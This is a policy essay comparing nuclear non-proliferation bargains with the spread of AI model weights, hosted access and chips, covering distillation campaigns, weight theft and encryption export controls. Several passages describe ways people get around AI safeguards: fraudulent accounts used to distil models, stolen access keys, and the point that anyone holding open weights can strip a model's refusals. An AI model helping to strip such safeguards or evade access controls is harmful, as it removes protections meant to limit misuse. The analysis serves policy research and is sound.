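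In 1946 Congress denied Britain access to information about U.S. atomic weapons. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952. An amendment of 2 July 1958, now in the U.S. Code under *International cooperation*, let the president share weapons information with an ally to improve the ally's designs, but only if the ally had already "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The United States and Britain signed an agreement the next day.

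*Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1959) gave Britain classified information to improve its ability to design and make nuclear weapons. Britain could also buy a complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, with enough enriched uranium to fuel it for ten years. The agreement ruled out any transfer of finished weapons. Neither country could pass what it received to another nation unless the supplier authorised this or had already given that nation the same information. Both had to maintain their security standards. An amendment published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1959) added non-nuclear parts of weapons to the items that could be transferred.

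The condition of "substantial progress" makes sense as a way to limit spread, because helping a state that already has the bomb does not increase the number of nuclear-armed states, whereas helping a beginner might. But the condition also gives a beginner a reason to keep working on a bomb alone until it qualifies for help.

Fear of spread explains these limits better than it explains why cooperation resumed. In a policy paper in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs*, the purposes of telling allies more were to help them plan better for a war and to make them readier to stand with the United States in a crisis, which would leave it freer to use its atomic weapons. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellites in late 1957, the American defence establishment felt vulnerable, and Prime Minister Macmillan used the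 moment to propose that the two countries pool their efforts. The preamble of 1958 mentions mutual defence but not spread. By 2014 the two governments had added a line on the danger that weapons technology would reach other states and non-state groups, as the amended *Agreement for Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense* (2014) shows.

France tried to follow the same route. By April 1960 it had tested two devices, and a French official asked John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, how the tests would affect France's claim to "substantial progress". The U.S. State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* (1960) records McCone's answer that the law and the congressional report interpreting it ruled out concluding that France had made enough progress to receive help with weapons design. McCone also refused help with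 underground tests, because giving it would cast doubt on American sincerity at the disarmament talks in Geneva. He left open the possibility of supplying enriched uranium for weapons a year later.

A newspaper report from that month, *Sharing Atom Secrets*, gives another reason. France would not let the United States store nuclear weapons on French soil unless France had a veto over their use. France did get a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1961, but according to a hearing before the U.S. Congress, it resembled those that West Germany, Greece, Turkey, the Netherlands and Italy had received, none of which had tested a bomb.

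### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries cooperate on peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, offered research reactors, training and information to states that accepted international oversight and limits on military use. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 relaxed the 1946 ban by allowing the president to share secret data on civilian reactors and the production of nuclear material, though that provision still prohibited sharing weapons designs.

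Hatz describes the programme both as an attempt to prevent nuclear war and as a Cold War strategy to strengthen American technological leadership and contain Soviet influence. About three years in, a secret progress report to the National Security Council called the first phase "political rather than technical". The main achievements by then were new relationships with other countries and American leadership in setting up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Generous terms for civil technology are therefore weak evidence of fear of spread, since a government that wanted only customers and friends would have offered much the same terms.

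Much of the knowledge served both civilian and military purposes, because reactor fuel and bomb material come from the same two processes. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. By 1960 many countries were planning or building plants for one or the other, and Robichaud writes that nuclear trade, especially under Atoms for Peace, accelerated this. He cites Matthew Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance: How "Atoms for Peace" Programs Cause Nuclear Insecurity* (2012).

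American officials saw the danger early, warning the National Security Council in the same progress report that India, Japan and others were reluctant to depend on the United States and appeared to be planning domestic or "uncontrolled" sources of nuclear material. This can support either side of the argument, since it shows that the recipients were gaining independence, but also that some would have sought it without American help, as Britain had.

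The Soviet Union was more cautious with its allies. It offered reactors to only a few countries and made them pay, even those that had supplied its weapons programme with raw materials. *The Soviet Union and the Atom* attributes this to Moscow's apparent awareness that an ally might eventually become the "fourth country" with the bomb. The two superpowers faced a similar risk in the 1950s but set very different terms, because the United States was competing for influence in countries that could refuse.

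### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the mid-1960s the superpowers were negotiating with each other to limit the bomb's spread, which Coe and Vaynman explain as collusion. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divided its members into two classes. Under Article I, the states that had already tested weapons promised not to pass them on or help others get them. Under Article II, all other members promised not to acquire them. These members also accepted IAEA safeguards on their civil programmes.

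In exchange for promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, the non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty received access to civil technology and a disarmament commitment. Article IV recognised an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promised technical cooperation. Article VI committed all members, including the nuclear-armed ones, to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament. This commitment set no deadline and was vaguer than the promise the non-nuclear members had made.

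Some allies also received a promise of protection outside the treaty. Robichaud describes these arrangements as transactional, since a country that wanted the protection of NATO or the Soviet Union had to give up its nuclear ambitions. Such a promise was probably worth more than a research reactor to an ally that feared invasion.

The treaty was weak at first. France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out. Inspectors could check only the materials and facilities that a government declared. Article IV permits enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, so a member could come very close to building a bomb without breaking any rule.

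### India's test and the suppliers' response

In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. It had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civil use. American intelligence had previously predicted that one more country could acquire nuclear weapons between 1966 and 1976. A year after the test, the CIA listed ten more countries that might acquire them.

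The terms of nuclear trade changed at about the same time. Exporters published a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. They also began to meet as the London Club, later the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. Membership of the treaty grew from 46 countries to 91 by 1975. The United States renewed its promises to protect allies in Europe and Asia that would go without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions.

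Of all these episodes, the suppliers' response to India's nuclear test gives the clearest evidence that fear of spread changed the terms. The test raised the estimated risk, the new rules were suited to reducing it, and exporters accepted limits on their own sales, which is hard to explain by commercial motives. Because India had shown that a reactor could supply material for a bomb, the rules also placed more conditions on reactor sales to many states that had done nothing wrong, including those with no interest in weapons.

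### Paying states not to enrich

The guidelines left the right to enrich and reprocess in place, and later American governments tried to persuade countries to give it up. *Atomic Inducements* (Volpe, 2017) describes two attempts. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the main suppliers to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have it, but they could not agree. The Obama administration then tried to make some of its civil nuclear agreements conditional on a promise not to enrich or reprocess, which supporters called the "gold standard". The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan accepted this condition, while Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia resisted.

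The United States had less to bargain with than in the 1950s. Its nuclear industry had shrunk, and a buyer that disliked American conditions could turn to France or Russia, and eventually to China. Sanctions against an ally would also harm the United States. Volpe therefore recommends buying such countries out with packages of political, economic and military assistance. He thinks this can work only at the earliest stage, before a country has built anything it would find hard to give up. Saudi Arabia and Jordan were plausible candidates in 2017, but Japan and South Korea were already too advanced.

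This advice is in tension with Volpe's argument that a state has the most leverage at an intermediate level of capability. The leader should offer inducements early, when the other side has the least to bargain with, while the other side should wait. Volpe acknowledges that such inducements may encourage other states to threaten to enrich uranium. Many non-aligned countries also object to any legally binding promise to give up a right that the treaty recognises.

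### What the forecasts missed

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The study behind his warning was closer to that number, although people often credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the difference between Kennedy's figure and today's. A month before the warning, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had named eight states that might get the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four others already had it, so the total would have been twelve.

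China, India and Israel built weapons and still have them. South Africa built six and dismantled them in 1989. So half of McNamara's candidates got the bomb, though two took longer than he expected. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on his list, got it too. His larger error was to think that many more countries could follow as costs fell. Forecasters at the time tended to treat the obstacles as technical. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country able to make atomic weapons had done so, though only a handful had been able to by then.

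Scholars disagree about how much of the restraint was due to the treaty. Robichaud compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". He thinks most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. Promises of protection reduced the benefits, while export controls and the threat of sanctions or force made a bomb harder or riskier to pursue. He cites research by the historian Jonathan Hunt that emphasises separate bargains within alliances. The treaty's compliance record doesn't settle the question, because states that don't want a bomb are the most likely to join. Argentina and Brazil had weapons programmes while outside the treaty, but neither has nuclear weapons today. Iraq ran a secret programme while it was a member.

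However, the treaty let neighbours show one another that they were not seeking weapons, so each could hold back without fearing that it was alone. It also gave suppliers a common standard for their export rules and inspectors a legal basis for their visits. Robichaud himself suggests that the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, which the treaty helped establish, may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or pressure. This is hard to test because a government that no longer considers building a bomb leaves few records of deciding against it.

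### Better terms or more pressure for those close to a bomb?

Progress towards a weapon did not reliably improve a state's terms. Britain and France were both American allies and had both tested bombs by 1960, but only Britain got help with weapons design. American officials were already worried in February 1958 about possible shared weapons research in Western Europe, according to the U.S. State Department's *US Embassy Paris Telegram 3600 to Department of State* (1958). This worry did not lead them to give France the terms that Britain received that summer.

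States outside the American alliances often faced pressure or force. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and the UN authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Iran and North Korea also received offers. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea two power reactors in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme, and in 2015 Iran received sanctions relief in return for limits on enrichment. Newcomers without such programmes had no comparable concession to offer.

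Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had a stronger bargaining position than any country just starting a nuclear programme, because Soviet weapons were already on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up. They gave up the weapons in exchange for economic and security assistance. South Korea's advanced nuclear industry likewise helped it to resist conditions that the United Arab Emirates accepted. But Vietnam and Jordan, which had no such industry, also resisted them, so the availability of other suppliers may explain this resistance as much as technical progress does.

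A state close to having a bomb was harder to ignore, but whether it received help or threats depended heavily on its relations with Washington and on what it could still give up. Britain received help in 1958 without giving up any of its weapons. It was a trusted ally that could contribute to a common defence, and the United States could no longer prevent it from having a bomb. Ukraine could offer to remove weapons altogether, while a state such as Iraq, with a programme but no bomb, was still weak enough for others to attack.

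## How does the spread of software and model weights differ from physical spread?

In the 1970s nuclear suppliers could put conditions on reactors because a bomb needs kilograms of a metal that few countries can make. The IAEA assumes that a state could build a bomb from about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Its inspectors look for missing material by comparing their measurements at a plant with the operator's records. Stealing model weights leaves no such shortfall, because the thief copies the file and the original stays in place. A recipient who passes the weights on also keeps a copy.

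Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how governments could check compliance with a ban on certain AI research. He calls AI systems "trivially copyable" and finds that data centres and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. AI therefore involves both physical goods and easily copied software, and a leader's bargaining position depends on which it is offering.

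### Fissile material, chips, hosted access and weights

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Hosted access | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more copy or unit | High: every kilogram takes an enrichment plant or a reactor | High: tens of thousands of dollars and a place in the factory's queue | Computing time for each answer | Close to zero |
| Does the owner notice a loss? | Usually, from a shortfall in the books | Only if someone checks on the chip after the sale | Often, from patterns of use, though sometimes late | Perhaps never |
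| Can the owner undo a transfer? | Sometimes, by taking fuel back | Rarely, but it can stop further deliveries | Yes, except for answers already given | No |
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight | Yes, if they can enter the building | The owner can count accounts, but not the people behind them | No |
| What else does the recipient need? | A weapon design and the industry to build it | Electricity, software and engineers | An internet connection and a way to pay | Chips and some engineers |
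| How fast does it lose value? | Hardly at all | Over several years | When the owner closes the account | Over months |

Chips resemble fissile material more than they resemble model weights. Few factories can make them, and customs officers can open a crate and count them. Buyers have moved some to forbidden places after the sale, but moving a chip does not create a second one. Unlike plutonium, chips also become outdated, so a leader that sells last year's chips gives up less than one that sells the newest.

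Hosted access limits the damage even from theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's access keys for AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key stops working once its owner cancels it, whereas stolen weights would keep working for as long as the thieves had chips to run them.

Model weights are the hardest case for inspectors. Yanliang Pan and Daihan Cheng, who study the spread of weapons of mass destruction, argue in an arms control magazine that when a capable model runs on local hardware, nobody can detect misuse, enforce the developer's guardrails or verify what the user does with it (*Unleashing AI for Peace*, 2025). They conclude that nuclear-style safeguards no longer suffice and propose taxing developers instead, according to how much their models could help someone make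 weapons of mass destruction. Their argument is strongest for a small group with a few servers. A state that wanted to use a model throughout its economy would need large data centres, which inspectors could find.

The only property of weights that favours the leader is that they quickly become outdated. A copy can be kept indefinitely, but better models will soon replace it.

### Open release

The simplest way for weights to spread is for their developer to publish them. The leader loses less of its advantage if the published models are further behind its best closed models.

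The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had put the lag at around three months, according to its list of findings, *Open-weight models*.

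The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking, where the fear of third parties is most concrete. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers open-weight models from two Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

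AISI gives several cautions about this estimate. It treats the result from simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and nobody was defending those networks. It did not tune the open models for its tests, which probably makes them look slightly worse than they are. The estimate applies only to hacking. Most importantly, the comparison ends before April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. The time open models took to match February's frontier does not show how long they will take to match April's.

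Later tests suggest that those jumps were hard to follow. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On the same simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. In 41 tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the target runs, which was the most serious result. The best American models gained it in 20 tasks on average. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the leading open-weight model, by then GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on hacking.

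Other measures put the lag anywhere from zero to eight months. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, although it was comparing Chinese models with American ones rather than open with closed. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked only about two months behind. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that the public can't see. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, likewise finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the open models, and the hosting may be poor. At the other extreme, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI when users voted on web pages the models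 had coded.

These results are compatible, since a model can be excellent at building web pages but mediocre at breaking into networks. A government worried about cyberattacks should look at the lag in hacking, while one worried about its companies' sales may learn more from the votes.

Developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, and as AISI explains, anyone with the weights can remove the model's built-in refusals. The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to use the stronger closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have comparable open ones, but this helps only if the repairs reach users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn repairs that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet sent to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

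### Theft of weights

A developer that keeps its weights private has to protect them from outsiders and from its own staff. The most detailed public study of the problem, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, listed 38 ways to attack a company that holds weights and described five levels of security. RAND thought that the highest level, which would hold off the most capable state agencies, would take years of work and help from governments to reach. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger security for its most capable models, meant to stop criminals and most other attackers, but did not claim it would stop the most sophisticated states.

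The size of model weights gives some protection if a company limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. A model with 2.8 trillion weights takes up 1.4 terabytes even when each weight is compressed to four bits. At 10 megabits per second, copying it would take about 13 days, which gives the company a chance to notice. Without such a limit, size gives little protection. The criminals in Anthropic's report took more than a terabyte from one technology company, and in another case they began large-scale theft within hours of first getting access. Those victims were ordinary businesses, which presumably guard customer records less closely than AI developers guard their best models.

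Employees are harder to stop than outsiders because they are allowed to access the company's systems. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. According to the indictment, he started in May 2022, and Google did not discover the copying until December 2023. The files were not weights, but a company could be as slow to notice that its weights had been copied, so a lack of reported weight thefts is poor evidence that none has happened.

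Weights can also leak from someone the owner chose to share them with. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied and accepted a licence for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted them on the internet. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but other copies remained online. The weights had spread onward to people who had never accepted the licence, so its conditions could not bind them.

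### Distillation

Distillation needs only a model's answers, not its weights. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of use.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting exchanges, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day. OpenAI made similar complaints about DeepSeek that month in a letter to a US House committee, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse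 Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

The campaigns continued after the companies had spoken publicly about them. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told American lawmakers that people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks from late April. That is more than the three earlier campaigns combined.

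The accusation became official in September, when the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy. China rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to hold back Chinese development, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

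There is fairly good evidence that large-scale distillation happened, because Anthropic could inspect its own traffic and matched accounts to particular laboratories and, in some cases, to their staff. The evidence that Chinese models depend on distillation is much weaker. The accusers have commercial and political reasons to believe that they do, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to China's AI industry.

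The agencies' account also has a problem with dates. They write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled several American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train its R1 and V3 models, and they date R1 to early 2025. But Epoch AI dates GPT-5 to August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but they could not have contributed to the R1 that surprised Washington. The agencies also write that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 in mid-July, so Fable 5 could have influenced the last weeks of training at most.

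Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason for Kimi K3's poor results in hacking. The explanation is plausible because a distiller can copy only what appears in a model's outputs, and the American models had their safeguards switched off in the joint test but have them on for customers. If it is right, an owner can sell access widely and still keep a model's most dangerous abilities from being copied. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, and Moonshot may have spent less effort on hacking.

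Distillation offsets part of the American advantage in chips. According to Just Security, the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 14%, and distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come close to American results with much less computing capacity. A company still needs chips to train a new model on the answers it has collected. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so chip controls limit it, but Anthropic supports those controls and therefore has an interest in that conclusion.

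The leader would find it difficult to prevent distillation without ending sales of its AI services. Uren describes a grey market that sells American AI services to professors, students and programmers in China, who mostly just want to use them. Some of the sellers record the conversations and sell the records to AI developers. A company could therefore buy training data produced by people who had no thought of distillation. Uren thinks only an almost complete ban on using the models would stop this, and the United States has already tried and abandoned something close to one.

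Model outputs can also spread from Chinese companies to American ones. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for one of its own models. Because Moonshot had published the weights, Thinking Machines didn't need a false account to get the model's outputs.

### Independent rediscovery

A rival may also work out on its own how to build a similar model. The Soviet Union would eventually have built the bomb this way even without its spies, and doing so is easier in AI because many of the necessary experiments are small. Scher cites a study of the improvements in method behind two large open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these improvements took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

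That figure slightly overstates the follower's prospects. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and some of the most valuable improvements help only at large scale. Few people have the necessary skills, and Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of researchers could contribute to the frontier. Still, a rival with good engineers and a moderate supply of chips can learn a great deal without receiving anything from the leader.

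Followers also seem to need less computing than pioneers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, which scored 150.0 on Epoch's index. Less than six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 after about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eleventh as many. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. The figures also don't show how Moonshot used so much less computing. It may have found better methods, read other people's papers or distilled American models, and it probably did some of each.

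This uncertainty affects policy, because a measure that works against one route may do nothing against another. Neither blocking false accounts nor guarding weights will prevent rediscovery. In the bargaining formula used earlier, rediscovery raises s0, the chance that the capability will spread even without a deal. The higher s0 is, the less a leader can add to it by sharing.

### Storing a model and serving it to many people

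Weights are of little use without chips. This is the main limit on the earlier points about copying, and how much it matters depends on what the recipient wants to do.

Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in July 2025, has 235 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the file takes up 470 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. To run the model, however, a user has to load the weights into the fast memory of AI chips. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of this memory, so the model needs four H200s, which leaves 94 gigabytes for the text it is processing.

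Heavier use takes more chips. A model performs about two operations per active weight for each token, so this one performs about 44 billion per token. An H200 can theoretically do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it manages a fifth of that in practice, it can process about 4,500 tokens a second, or 390 million a day.

| Use of the model | Tokens a day | H200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated network attack, at AISI's limit per attempt | 100 million | 4, to hold the weights |
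| A million people who each exchange 20,000 tokens | 20 billion | About 51 |
| A million people who each run an AI agent that uses 100 million tokens | 100 trillion | About 255,000 |

The numbers of people and the amounts they use are invented. Real systems save work by reusing text they have already processed, but they also need spare chips for busy hours. The gap between the top and bottom rows is so large that these corrections hardly matter.

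A criminal gang needs only the top row of the table. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Larger models cost more to set up, but a company or a well-funded gang could still afford them. A 1.4-terabyte file would almost fill ten H200s, so in practice a model of that size would need two servers with eight chips each. Epoch AI found in 2025 that smaller models, able to run on a consumer graphics card, matched the performance of frontier models from a year earlier or less.

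A rival government that wants AI agents in every ministry, factory and research institute could copy the weights in an afternoon and still need years to get the chips. Chip controls can therefore limit what a rival gains from weights that have already spread, but they do very little about criminals. A leader that fears third parties such as criminals has to prevent the weights from getting out.

### What happened when the United States tried to control encryption

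In the 1990s, the US government tried to stop the spread of encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and the police worried that criminals at home would use encryption. The government classed most encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence from the State Department to export it.

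How easily encryption software could be exported from the United States depended on the length of its key. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each additional bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many. In 1992 the US government agreed to give quick export approval to mass-market products with 40-bit keys. Netscape therefore made one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used idle time on about 120 computers to break a message from the foreign version in eight days.

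As a compromise, the office program Lotus Notes gave foreign customers 64-bit keys from 1996 but attached 24 of the bits to each message in a form that only the US National Security Agency (NSA) could read. The NSA therefore had to guess only 40 bits, while anyone else had to guess all 64.

The government then offered companies a bargain. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Department of Commerce, and for two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to get hold of users' keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. That autumn the government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. It also allowed exports of stronger products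 to banks, insurers and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies in more than 40 countries, trusting these customers with better terms before it extended them to the general public.

Strong encryption was spreading anyway. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released his program PGP in 1991, and copies soon went abroad over the internet. The federal government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters printed its source code, took the books to Europe and scanned them back into a computer. By June 1999, a survey at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries other than the United States.

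The controls also faced a challenge in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and sued when the government told him he needed a licence. In May 1999 three judges of a federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* that the licensing rules violated freedom of speech. The court later withdrew that ruling so that a larger group of judges could hear the case.

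In January 2000, the US government relaxed its rules on exporting encryption. Companies could now sell encryption of any strength to private customers in most countries after a single technical review, and anyone could publish source code freely on the internet as long as they notified the government. Countries under American embargo remained excluded. A few months later, an appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the constitution protects source code as speech, but the main dispute was already over.

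Fear of spread clearly shaped the early terms. Officials said so, weak keys did keep foreign messages readable, and trusted buyers received stronger products. It is harder to tell why the government later relaxed the controls. Strong encryption in the wrong hands was no less harmful to the NSA than before, but American controls no longer kept it out of those hands. The controls were also hurting American software companies, which had lobbied against them for years, and the government risked losing in court. These factors came together within about two years, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

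A restriction built into software can be as hard to recall as the software itself. Encryption products weakened to meet export rules remained in use after those rules ended. In 2015, security researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, which by then anyone could break cheaply.

In the 1990s any ordinary computer could run the encryption program PGP, so once the code was abroad the United States had nothing else to withhold. Someone who has downloaded an AI model still needs chips to run it, and the United States can withhold those.

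### Intrusion software

Governments tried again to control software exports, this time with hacking tools. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 exporting countries in 2013, agree on lists of goods and software to control and then write their own national rules. In December 2013 they added an entry on "intrusion software", after reports that European companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. The entry covered the systems for creating, delivering and directing spyware, along with the technology for developing it. It didn't cover the spyware itself, because members wanted to control the sellers without treating everyone whose phone had been infected as an exporter.

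The word "technology" proved too broad because it covered explanations of software flaws. The best way to get a flaw repaired is to tell the program's maker, who may be in another country, how an attacker could use it, but the same explanation shows how to build an attack. When the US Department of Commerce proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, security companies and researchers protested that they would need licences to warn one another. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt the disclosure of flaws and the response to attacks. The American rules took effect only in 2022.

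Wassenaar's controls also generally exempt software that has been made freely available to everyone. A company that sells a hacking tool to one foreign customer may need a licence, while someone who publishes a similar tool for the whole world does not. The US encryption rules of 2000 treated published source code similarly. Officials had practical reasons for this, because a licence needs a named recipient and published software has none. As a result, this kind of control covers only transfers over which the seller has some influence, and not public releases, whose spread nobody can influence.

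### What can a leader lend, and what can it only give?

Hosted access is the easiest thing to lend because the leader can offer it for a month, watch how the recipient uses it, and end it if the recipient breaks the agreement. The leader cannot take back answers already given, so a patient recipient may keep some of the ability after the access ends. Request limits reduce that loss, as do safeguards that hide the most dangerous abilities.

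The leader has little power over chips already in a foreign data centre, but it can withhold future shipments. This matters to the recipient because it will want newer chips in a year or two, and large orders take time to deliver. The leader can therefore promise a series of shipments and stop if the recipient cheats. If it delivers everything at once, it gives up that threat.

The leader cannot take back model weights once it has shared them. The recipient therefore has to carry out any promise it makes in return before the transfer, or the leader needs some other way to punish a breach. The leader could withhold the next model, which is a fairly strong penalty while models become outdated within months. That would not undo a leak to criminals, who may be content with the old model.

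The value of shared weights therefore depends heavily on their age. If open-weight models are four months behind in general ability and six or seven in hacking, a leader that hands over a year-old model adds little to what anyone can already download. The recipient gains little more than a second supplier. The newest weights would be worth far more to the recipient, but the leader has the most reason to keep those.

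Lending access to a model is safer for the leader, but the recipient has to trust the leader not to cut it off for some unrelated reason once its hospitals or banks depend on the service. A government with that worry may prefer a weaker model that it can keep.

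## How has fear of diversion shaped the terms on chips for third countries?

A government that fears diversion has to set terms for countries it does not regard as rivals, because diverted chips pass through them. The United States began in October 2022 with rules on sales to China. It then announced a licensing system for the whole world, abandoned that system before anyone had to comply, and made separate deals with Gulf states. By November 2026, a Brazilian or Singaporean company needed an American licence for the most advanced chips.

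### From China to 43 countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Department of Commerce, wrote the first chip rules to hold back China's armed forces. Its stated aims all concerned China itself. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) lists them as making it harder for China to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses.

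Chinese buyers could still order through companies elsewhere. In October 2023 BIS responded by extending the licence requirement to 43 countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports. BIS also began to require a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Sales to the Singapore branch of a Beijing company therefore needed a licence, but sales to a Singaporean company did not.

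BIS chose the 43 countries from lists it already had. Group D:5 contains the countries under arms embargo, and D:4 contains countries that raise missile technology concerns, including much of the Middle East. These lists conveniently covered likely transit countries, but they did not measure how many chips had gone missing in each country.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" (the AI Diffusion Rule). Earlier rules had allowed sales to many countries without a licence, so chips could reach China through them. According to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025), the new rule addressed this by requiring a licence for every destination, with exceptions for those that posed less risk.

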